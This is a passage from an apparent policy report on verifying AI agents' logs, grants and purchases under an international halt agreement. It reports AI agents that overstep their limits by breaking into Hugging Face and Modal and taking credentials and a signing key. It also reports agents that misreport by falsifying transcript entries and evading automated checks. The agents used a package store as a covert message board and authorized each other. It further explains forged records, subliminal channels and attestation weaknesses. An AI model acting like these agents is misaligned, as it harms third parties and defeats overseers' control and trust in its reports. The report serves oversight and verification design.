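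Hugging Face could also publish its evidence without OpenAI's permission. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's longer account of July 29 contains lines of code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report is almost entirely text. But Hugging Face could record only what happened on its own machines. The agents also broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used a stranger's account at the storage service. Each of those systems would need its own second writer.

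### What the investigators could answer

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The answers about instructions, permission, concealment and contact with people matter most for a halt trigger.

| Question | What the records showed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| What had people told the agents to do? | To use only the specified weakness; the instructions warned that other methods would fail | Whether the agents also took messages from other agents as instructions |
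| Did the agents have permission? | Agents often reasoned that the attack was outside their task | How common this was, since the check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Did they conceal what they did? | They often tried to get past automated checks, but rarely reasoned about hiding from people | Whether the search missed subtler deception |
| Did they tell a person? | Three to six agents considered it and none did | Whether any did so in the missing activity |

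The exact prompt is still not public. Forlini notes that OpenAI left it out of its report and did not respond to a request for comment about it. The prompt is the closest thing to a grant in this case, so an inspector conducting a halt inquiry would need the original text, not a summary.

It was easier than in most cases to judge whether the agents had permission, because only Hugging Face could allow anyone into its production systems. No instruction from OpenAI could have authorized the attack. One agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is useful evidence of what the agent had worked out, but the attack would have been unauthorized whatever the agent reasoned.

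Agents also asked one another for permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner and dropped the idea when another agent objected. None of these agents had any authority over Hugging Face to pass on, so no delegation chain led back to a person. An inspector reading a single transcript might still mistake these exchanges for one.

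Suppose a version of rule T-1 covered credentials and kept the 72-hour deadline. The agents took the first working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and OpenAI received no report from any agent. OpenAI's own alert came nine days later. This clear breach alone would disprove a claim that every acquisition was either permitted or reported in time, even with gaps in the transcripts.

Earlier acquisitions are harder to judge because OpenAI had some warning of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the package store as a message board and advised that the test could continue. The people who handled a more serious breach of the store on July 5 did not grasp the significance of the messages.

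Whether the operator "learned of" those acquisitions depends on the wording of the trigger. Someone at the company knew part of what had happened, but no agent had reported anything, and the people with the power to act did not understand it. If any employee's knowledge counted as disclosure, a developer could avoid a halt because one engineer had seen a puzzling alert. Requiring a report to a named address would prevent this, but it would also count an acquisition as undisclosed even if the operator's own monitoring caught it within minutes. That seems right if the trigger is meant to measure the agents' conduct, but harsh if it is meant to measure the operator's control.

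### Who set the terms

OpenAI defined the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself, the effectiveness of the safeguards, or whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern. The investigators saw one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package store on July 6, and none of the messages that the replacement removed from the live system. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it preserved the old store's data, so those messages may still exist.

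The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

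The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to catch. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

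GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

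Using a model from another company would reduce this risk. Hugging Face analysed its own log with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, after the safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests. The investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. A halt inspector would therefore need a capable model that the developer under inspection neither made nor controls.

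Some critics reject the word "independent" because OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, could edit the result and can decide whom to invite after the next incident. They would prefer investigators with legal powers like those of the US agency that examines plane crashes. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledge that they need good relations with AI companies. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

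The history of the visits supports both views. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, raised their computing limits and supplied data that made its first selection look poor, which a company trying to cover up the incident would be unlikely to do. But the investigators had originally agreed to only two days, and they found the falsified entries on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had declined to extend the work, the public report would have been based on less than half of the attack and would not have mentioned the false entries.

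CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details than it had volunteered, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. A halt trigger that applied only to released models would have the same gap.

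### What signed grants and outside logs would have changed

Signed grants would have helped mostly with the ordinary cases. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the package store until early July, so a login did not identify which workload was using the store. Separate credentials would have made it much easier to trace an action to a run. If the agents' tools had refused any request that lacked a grant from OpenAI's authorization server, a message saying "GO" would have had no effect on those tools.

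Grants would have done less to stop the attack itself. The leaked Hugging Face credentials worked for anyone who held them, and only Hugging Face could have changed that, by tying each credential to a private key. The agents also exploited software flaws to run code without permission, which would have bypassed any check for a grant.

The incident also produced properly signed permissions that no person had approved. On June 26, a flaw in the package store caused it to issue a valid administrator token to an agent that had no right to one. On July 13, agents obtained the store's signing key and made their own administrator credentials. An inspector who checked only the signatures would have accepted them all. The system that issues permissions therefore has to run where the agents can't reach it, and an inspector should match each permission with a separate record of a person's approval.

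If outside witnesses had received checkpoints of the transcripts and the message store every minute, the investigators would have known the latest time each entry could have been written. They could also have shown whether anyone had changed the messages between July 13 and the copy on July 20. Checkpoints would not have helped with the false entries or the missing activity.

A network gateway outside the agents' control would probably have made the largest difference. The test was supposed to run without internet access, so any connection to Hugging Face would have been a warning, whatever the transcripts contained. The agents got out through the package store, which had internet access, so the gateway would have had to record the store's traffic as well as theirs. Someone would also have had to read the alerts. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents'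 chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and staff had already seen one alert in June and let the test continue.

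## Giving another state access to the records without exposing secrets

After the July attack, OpenAI chose whom to invite and could edit what its invitees published. A foreign government that suspected a breach of a halt trigger might not be invited. Its inspector would first need to know which records the law requires developers to keep, and whether anyone abroad has a right to see them.

### What the law requires

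Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep agents' logs. It requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". A 2026 amendment postponed this requirement. Zhao and colleagues note that it now starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts. An agent that rents servers for a load test would normally fall outside both lists.

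Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Standards bodies are drafting guidance on logging, but Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in the drafts they could read. A company could therefore comply fully without recording the price field needed for a budget check.

The Act lets a European authority request the logs of a high-risk system from its provider, even if the provider is American or Chinese, but it gives governments outside the EU no such right. It also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research, and most testing before a product reaches the market, so it largely doesn't cover agents that work only inside a laboratory.

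American state laws deal more with reports than with logs. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, so developers would seldom have to report an agent that quietly rented a server. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. None of the three laws gives a foreign government a right to the reports or to the evidence behind an audit.

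China imposes comparable duties, though not with agents in mind. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Its Data Security Law forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without approval from Chinese authorities. A halt agreement would have to settle whether an inspector counts as such a body. If inspectors do count, a Chinese developer that wanted to clear itself would still need its government's permission to open its logs.

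### Access by invitation

In practice, governments get access to foreign AI companies mostly because the companies allow it. In an answer of December 3, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a British minister described "strong relationships" between the country's AI Security Institute and developers, including Anthropic, and said the institute tests the most capable models before deployment. The minister mentioned no power to demand records. Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

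On November 27, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full text of a METR assessment that the company had partly redacted. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

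The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. The letter set a deadline of December 11. A rival state requesting a million log entries would presumably meet more resistance than Britain, a US ally that wanted one document.

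### Anthropic's redactions

The assessment shows what an outsider can learn when the developer controls publication. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR worked with benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the team concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

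METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the gaps were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

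A foreign reader therefore gets a conclusion and a list of what is missing. This is better than not disclosing the omissions, but the reader can't weigh the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Small differences in wording matter most near a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a halt trigger had been set at two, a foreign government with only the public version could not have known how close the company was to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"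 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

Redaction doesn't always do this much damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies withheld information that mattered to its conclusions. The subject probably explains part of the difference. Evidence of how a company speeds up its research can reveal methods worth copying, while evidence that an agent took a password is mainly embarrassing. A halt inquiry into acquisitions should be closer to the password case, but the log entries it needs often contain both kinds of information.

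### What a full log would give away

A single log entry can expose several secrets. An order for 300 hours on a certain type of machine shows the size of an experiment, and the agent's instructions may describe an unpublished training method. If a customer runs the agent, the results may include the customer's documents. The log of a break-in can contain working instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites two of these risks as reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

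A host state might refuse another state full access to a developer's records even if the developer had nothing to hide and wanted to prove it. The developer's agents may work for the host state's armed forces, and a rival's inspectors could use that access to spy.

Negotiators can choose among several ways of showing less than the whole log.

| Method | What the foreign state learns | What stays hidden | What it could miss |
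|---|---|---|---|
| Opening chosen entries | The full content of the entries it asks for | The content of all other entries | A breach that it didn't know to ask about |
| Random sampling | The content of, say, 5% of entries | The other 95% | Rare breaches |
| Reading room | The verdict and any notes the host clears | The records, apart from what its inspector remembers | Records that the host keeps out of the room |
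| Neutral inspector | The verdict | All the records | The inspector's mistakes or bias |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether one stated condition holds | Prices, sellers and dates | Anything outside that condition |

Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat them as complementary. These methods are complementary too, because one can often narrow a gap left by another.

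### Opening chosen entries

A developer can publish only its checkpoints and reveal individual entries later if an inspector asks. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, splits each entry into encrypted content and a short record that includes the content's hash. It builds its hash chain and trees from the short records, so the published roots reveal nothing about what the agent did.

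Each entry has its own key. The recorder starts with one master secret and uses a one-way function, HKDF, to derive a key for each batch of entries and then a key for each entry in the batch:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

If the inspector wants to see order 7731, the developer hands over the encrypted content, the entry's key, the short record and an inclusion proof. The inspector decrypts the content, checks that its hash matches the one in the record, and checks the record against the root published in November. The key opens only that entry, because nobody can derive the batch key from it.

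The short records still include the tool's name and the time in readable form, so an inspector who received all of them could see how often an agent placed orders and when it was busy. The inspector could also guess predictable content. If an entry contains little except a price, the inspector could hash one likely price after another until the result matched. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing it would prevent this.

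The scheme also depends on the developer's cooperation. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a subpoena, can open the whole batch. The host state could probably force the developer to hand over the master secret, while the foreign state would see only what the developer agreed to open. The developer could also delete the encrypted content, so an outside party should hold a copy, which it couldn't read without the keys.

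The inspector has to choose the entries, since a developer would choose harmless ones. This works well only when the inspector has a lead, such as a cloud bill or a victim's complaint that points to a particular order.

### Sampling

With no lead, the inspector can open entries at random. The draw has to come after the developer has committed to the log, and neither side should be able to influence it:

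1. The developer sends a checkpoint that fixes the content and order of all 10,000 entries.
2. The developer and the inspector each pick a secret number and send the other its hash.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and a program combines them to select 500 entries.
4. The developer opens those entries.

Each side's hash commits it to a number before it sees the other side's number, so neither can control the result. The agreement should count a refusal to reveal the number as a failed inspection. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the draw could claim a technical fault and ask for another draw.

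Suppose 10 of the 10,000 entries are violations. The chance that a sample of 500 misses them all is

(9,500/10,000) × (9,499/9,999) × … × (9,491/9,991) ≈ 0.60

So an inspector who has seen 5% of the developer's secrets would find no violations about 60% of the time. The result depends heavily on how common violations are.

| Violations in 10,000 entries | Chance that a sample of 500 misses them all | Entries to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
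|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 60% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 0.6% | About 300 |

A single breach contradicts a claim under rule T-1, so the top row matters most, and sampling is nearly useless there. Sampling works better against a developer that breaks the rule every month. If each month's log had 10 violations and the inspector drew a new sample of 500 each time, the inspector would have about a 5% chance of missing every violation for six months.

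Sampling is also poor at finding overspending. An inspector who drew the $900 order that took the agents past their $10,000 budget could not tell that it broke the budget without adding up the other orders.

A better plan is to open every entry that records a purchase, a new account, a new credential or a new copy of the agent, and sample only the others. This would expose little, since the budget example might have fewer than 30 purchases among thousands of file changes. But the harness writes the labels and could mislabel a purchase as a file change. The random sample would catch this if it happened often. The inspector would still need the providers' bills to find orders that were never logged.

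### Reading rooms and neutral inspectors

Answering some questions requires an inspector who can read widely and follow up on anything that looks odd. A reading room allows this while keeping the records on the developer's premises. The inspector works there on a machine with no outside connection and takes away only notes that the host has cleared.

Anthropic has come fairly close to this with METR. In October 2026, it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members work on company hardware and premises with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

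Inspection by a foreign state is weakest when the host clears the inspector's notes, because a host that can remove any secret can also remove evidence of a breach. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a short form with space for the verdict, the order numbers of any purchases that broke the rule, and the names of missing records. The host could check that the form contained nothing else, but could not edit the answers. The inspector should also have the right, as METR does, to disclose that a redaction affected the finding.

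An inspector who spends a week reading about a new training method will go home knowing roughly how it works, and the host can't erase that knowledge. If the inspector works for a rival government, that may be unacceptable, however short the inspector's report form is. The two states might therefore appoint a neutral inspector, who reads everything and gives both of them the same verdict.

Neutrality between states is harder to achieve than independence from a company. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR could meet that standard, but it is based in California, and Beijing would have little reason to treat it as neutral. A panel with one American member, one Chinese member and one from a third country might be more acceptable, but it would probably split its vote in the cases that matter.

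A neutral inspector would also be an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. An organization holding agents' logs from several countries would attract much more capable attackers, which is a good reason for a neutral inspector to use a reading room as well.

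The foreign state would still have to trust the inspector's verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement, and that companies don't make the structured claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. This objection is weaker if the parties have already agreed on the claim and the rule for deciding it. The inspector then has to decide whether one order had a grant or a timely report, which takes less judgement than estimating how dangerous a company's research is.

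### Proving a total without showing the purchases

A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector verify that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It could show that agents stayed within a $10,000 spending limit without disclosing any price.

For each order *i*, the cloud provider takes the price *p*ᵢ and a random number *r*ᵢ and computes a commitment:

*C*ᵢ = *g*^(*p*ᵢ) × *h*^(*r*ᵢ)

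Here *g* and *h* are public values in a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how one relates to the other. The random number *r*ᵢ hides the price *p*ᵢ, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different price that fits the same commitment. The provider signs *C*ᵢ for the inspector and gives *p*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ only to the developer.

The inspector then multiplies the commitments together. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the result is a commitment to the total:

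*C* = *g*^(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …)

Finally, the developer supplies a range proof showing that the total hidden in *C* lies between 0 and 10,000. An ordinary computer can make and check such a proof for a few dozen purchases in seconds. In the budget example, the developer could not produce a valid proof, because the logged orders alone came to $14,000.

It matters that the provider makes the commitments, because a developer that made its own could understate every price. Unless it had to prove that no price was negative, it could also invent a purchase of minus $4,000 to bring a $14,000 total down to $10,000. The total covers only the orders whose commitments the inspector received, so it would leave out any made through an account with an undisclosed provider.

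Under T-1, a developer whose agents went over budget would have to prove that a timely report exists for every order above the limit, which is a more complicated claim. Proving that a logged action met a policy without revealing the action's content is a related step that Bindschaedler and colleagues leave to future work.

Researchers have recently extended such proofs to AI models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. In a halt inquiry, this could stop a harness from attributing one developer's output to another. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. These proofs don't show what the harness did with the response.

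The proofs still require a lot of computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip for a 400-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a million-token transcript would take about two and a half hours. That is practical for a few disputed transcripts, but hardly for everything a large laboratory's agents write.

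A proof also covers only the question the parties turned into formulas beforehand, and nobody would have thought to include whether OpenAI's agents had falsified their transcripts.

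## Checking that a foreign developer has not forged its records

A zero-knowledge proof that spending stayed within a budget is only as reliable as the prices used in it. Sampling and reading rooms have the same weakness, because somebody may have falsified the records before the inspector sees them. How much the inspector can still trust depends on who falsified them.

| Possible forger | What it could falsify | What should still hold |
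|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own transcript, and any record whose key it steals | Grants, gateway logs and bills that it can't reach |
| An employee | Whatever their job lets them edit | Earlier checkpoints, colleagues' records and bills |
| The developer | The agent log, the grant log and the reports | Witnesses' checkpoints, bills, bank records, and staff who refuse to lie |
| The developer with its government | All of these, plus the records of domestic providers, banks and witnesses | Checkpoints already abroad, foreign sellers' records, equipment that both states sealed, and people willing to talk |

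The agent is the easiest forger to guard against, since the operator usually wants to catch it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, but they could not have altered records on a system they could not access. If an engineer deleted an embarrassing grant of authority, the log would no longer match its last checkpoint.

Forgery is harder to detect when the whole organization takes part, because the developer controls its harness, authorization server and mail server and can make them produce any records it wants. The inspector then needs records from the cloud provider and the bank, but a government can prevent the inspector from relying on those too.

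### Valid signatures on false records

Suppose the host government doesn't want to lose a training run over the unlogged $900 order. It could have the authorization server sign a grant that covers the purchase. It could also hide the purchase by ordering the cloud provider to reissue its bill and the bank to amend its statement. Every signature on the new documents would be valid, because checking a signature shows only that the text was signed with the right private key.

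The forged records would also agree with one another, which normally reassures an auditor, but agreement is weak evidence if one authority can change all the records at once. Suppose each of three records has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that all three are false is 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if a single government order would change them all.

A signer can also falsely disown a genuine record. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security textbook, describes how a state could do this with a signed message by claiming that an official had defected with the key. A developer whose signed log showed an unauthorized purchase could similarly claim that its key had been stolen. The excuse would be plausible, since OpenAI's agents took a signing key in July.

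### Foreign witnesses and backdated grants

Witnesses outside the host state are the cheapest defence, provided they receive checkpoints before anyone has a reason to lie. Suppose an inquiry opens on November 20, and the developer produces a grant for another $5,000, dated November 4 at 9:30 a.m., which would cover both the $4,000 of logged overspending and the $900 order. But foreign witnesses have received a checkpoint of the grant log every minute since the agreement took effect, so the inquiry can check the grant against the checkpoints from that morning.

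If the developer inserted the grant among the entries for November 4, the log would no longer match that day's checkpoints, and a grant added at the end would visibly come too late. The developer could claim that a fault kept a real grant out of the log, but the parties can rule out that excuse by agreeing that unlogged grants don't count.

Because witnesses see only hashes, a more careful developer could log a secret $1 million grant every morning and reveal one only if it needed an excuse. To prevent this, each order should include the number of the grant that permits it, and the inspector should be able to open every grant for the period in dispute. The inspector would then see any unused $1 million grants, which the developer would have difficulty explaining.

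Checkpoints also don't protect against a lie that the developer planned from the start. If it decided on November 4 to log a false grant, the witnesses would preserve that grant. Checkpoints do make it much harder to change the records later, which still matters because a developer often won't know in advance which purchase will cause trouble.

The host government may control some of the witnesses. If it controls two, they might sign two versions of the log or refuse to sign at all. Requiring signatures from five of seven witnesses would protect against both. Getting two versions approved would take at least three dishonest witnesses, and if the two refused to sign, the other five could still approve a checkpoint. No group smaller than seven provides both protections. Two witnesses from each rival state and three from other countries would be a reasonable split, though the host could still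 get two versions approved if one neutral witness colluded with its pair.

The host could also block the messages and claim that a cable broke. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal to cooperate either as a sign of a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in its own right. The second seems fairer for a short gap in the checkpoints, but a month-long gap just before an inquiry would deserve much more suspicion.

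### Seismic stations on another state's soil

States have faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. To verify a ban on small underground explosions, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have needed seismometers inside the other's territory. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) puts the required spacing between stations at 100 to 1,000 kilometres. Each station would run unattended on land the suspected cheater controlled.

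The monitoring state feared that the host would replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day, while the host feared that a sealed foreign box would send home more than seismic data. Encryption would have kept the host from reading what the box sent, so Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, looked for a way to authenticate the data while leaving it readable.

*Sandia's FACT Site*, from Sandia National Laboratories, dates the lab's National Seismic Station to 1978. For each one-second block of data, the station computed a short code from the data and a secret key, and sent the code with the data. The host could read the block immediately but couldn't compute a valid code for an altered one. The key was deep in a borehole, near the seismometers, and the equipment destroyed it if anyone tried to raise the package. The station also switched to a new key at intervals.

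*Nuclear Command and Control* describes a design in which engineers put seismometers in a steel tube in a hole and filled the hole with concrete. Seismometers are unusually hard to tamper with unnoticed, because they would probably detect anyone who tried to dig them out. Random inspections added protection.

A code that the host can't compute might contain a secret message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a way for the host to check. In its example, the message has 48 bits of information followed by 16 zeros. The sender encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key, and the host receives a different key that can only decrypt. The host can therefore read each message before forwarding it and confirm that it contains only the expected information and the zeros.

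The host can't encrypt a false reading because it lacks the secret key. If it guesses, the chance that a random 64-bit string decrypts to a message ending in 16 zeros is

2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 1/65,536

Simmons then found that the sender could cheat by secretly having two encryption keys, if messages encrypted with either one decrypt to the same reading. The sender uses the first key to signal 0 and the second to signal 1. The host decrypts the message, finds what it expected and passes on the hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that some digital signatures could hide as much information as the open message contained.

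Even a few bits hidden in a sensor's reports could have given away a nuclear missile's location. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of such channels to a 1978 American plan for hiding Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would have moved 100 missiles among the silos, and Soviet sensors would have reported whether each silo was full. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the Soviet Union had learned which silos were full, it would no longer have had to attack all 1,000.

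The United States never carried out the plan. *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that Simmons attributed this to the cost, not the flaw. The article could not establish how the hidden communication in the story would have worked, so the story's details are somewhat uncertain, although the mathematics of subliminal channels is sound.

American and Soviet scientists eventually set up stations in each other's countries, with much simpler safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment (1988), which advised the US Congress, describes a 1986 agreement between an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations near each country's main test sites, with joint crews and open data. The Los Angeles Times article *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets* reports that the American side had been receiving data from the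 Soviet Union since March 1987.

A foreign recorder in an AI company's data centre would raise the same two fears, with model secrets in place of missile locations. The host could insist on a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the recorder could not choose between signatures. The host could also fix the length and timing of every message, and recompute each checkpoint's hash from its own copy of the log.

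### Keys that neither state holds alone

If the recorder and the foreign state share a secret key, the foreign state can also forge entries. It has a motive, because an invented purchase could halt a rival's training. The host therefore needs protection from false accusations as much as the foreign state needs it from false records.

The seismic designers dealt with denials and stolen keys by having the equipment generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. No official had a copy, so nobody could blame a defector. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* contains Simmons's fullest answer, which was to link two or more authentication channels, with each party contributing its own. Each party has to trust only the channel it supplied. An undetectable forgery would require every party to collude, and an outside arbiter could check the result.

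For an agent log, the recorder could protect each checkpoint with one key from the host and another from the foreign state. Then the host couldn't remove the $900 order, and the foreign state couldn't add one. When many states need to check the same data, public-key signatures are more practical. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended them for all critical stations in the global test-ban network.

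States can also divide a single key. Suppose the code for resetting a recorder is the number *C*, and an engineer chooses a random slope *a* and draws the line

*y* = *C* + *ax*

The host gets the point on the line at *x* = 1, and the foreign state gets the point at *x* = 2. Two points determine a line, so the host and the foreign state can find *C* together. If the host has (1, 10) and the foreign state has (2, 13), the slope is 3 and *C* is 7. Neither can find *C* alone, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, so that one point gives no information about *C*.

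Joint control makes sense for the log but not for the grants. If a foreign government had to sign every grant, it could stop a competitor's work by refusing. It could do the same if agents had to wait for a jointly signed record before acting, so the recorder should keep running on the host's key during an outage and mark the affected entries.

Simmons assumed that a sound system for collecting the data already existed, and addressed only what might happen to the data afterwards. For an agent, collecting the data soundly is most of the problem. If the harness gives the recorder a false entry, both states' keys will only protect that false entry from later changes.

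### Sellers beyond the host state's reach

A seller in another country can keep a record that the developer's own government can't easily change. In June 2026, when a model at OpenAI gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government service, the US government could not have ordered changes to any access logs on the Australian side. An agent that bought a server from a foreign provider would leave a similar record with that provider.

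The coverage would be patchy because an agent can make most of its purchases from domestic sellers, and a developer that wanted to hide purchases could restrict its agents to those sellers. The agreement could require domestic sellers to send foreign witnesses a hash of each receipt when they accept an order. The host government could still force a seller to lie, but it would have to do so at the time of purchase, before anyone knew that the purchase mattered.

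Foreign providers might also lie, perhaps because their own government wants a rival to stop training. A provider should therefore have to produce the order signed by the agent. It could invent a bill, but it couldn't forge the agent's signature without stealing the agent's private key.

### Equipment in the host's hands

The obvious place for a recorder, whether or not it is jointly controlled, is the developer's data centre, but there the developer can try to tamper with it undisturbed between inspections.

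The IAEA has long worked under this arrangement. In the late 1980s, Sandia built it a video system that authenticated the signal between the camera and the recorder and showed signs of any tampering. Ten units completed tests simulating two and a half years of operation without losing any footage. More recently, the IAEA has described a network of over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, along with more than 23,000 seals. Its newer cameras have three layers of cryptographic protection and tamper-indicating housings.

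*CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) says that a sensor should sign all its data at the source, number every message so that a deletion leaves a gap, and have an enclosure that destroys the private key if anyone tampers with it. Someone must also issue, replace and cancel the keys for every device, which *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) treats as a challenge in itself.

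Inspectorates can share equipment too. According to Sandia's 1989 account, Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, was trying out two of the video units. Simmons's linked channels suit shared instruments well, because recipients with different interests all have to trust the same readings.

The nearest equivalent for software is attestation. A chip with a built-in private key computes a hash of the software it is running. It signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the inspector, so nobody can reuse an old answer. If the hash matches that of the recorder both states approved, and the chip is genuine, the inspector knows the developer hasn't replaced the recorder with another program.

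Physical possession of the chip weakens this evidence considerably. A state with a good laboratory and plenty of time may be able to extract the chip's key, which would let any computer imitate the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state could use an extracted key to fake an AI chip's location, and that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Attestation is therefore much stronger against a dishonest employee than against a government. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a workshop report, stresses that both the verifier and the inspected party need physical protection for sensitive components.

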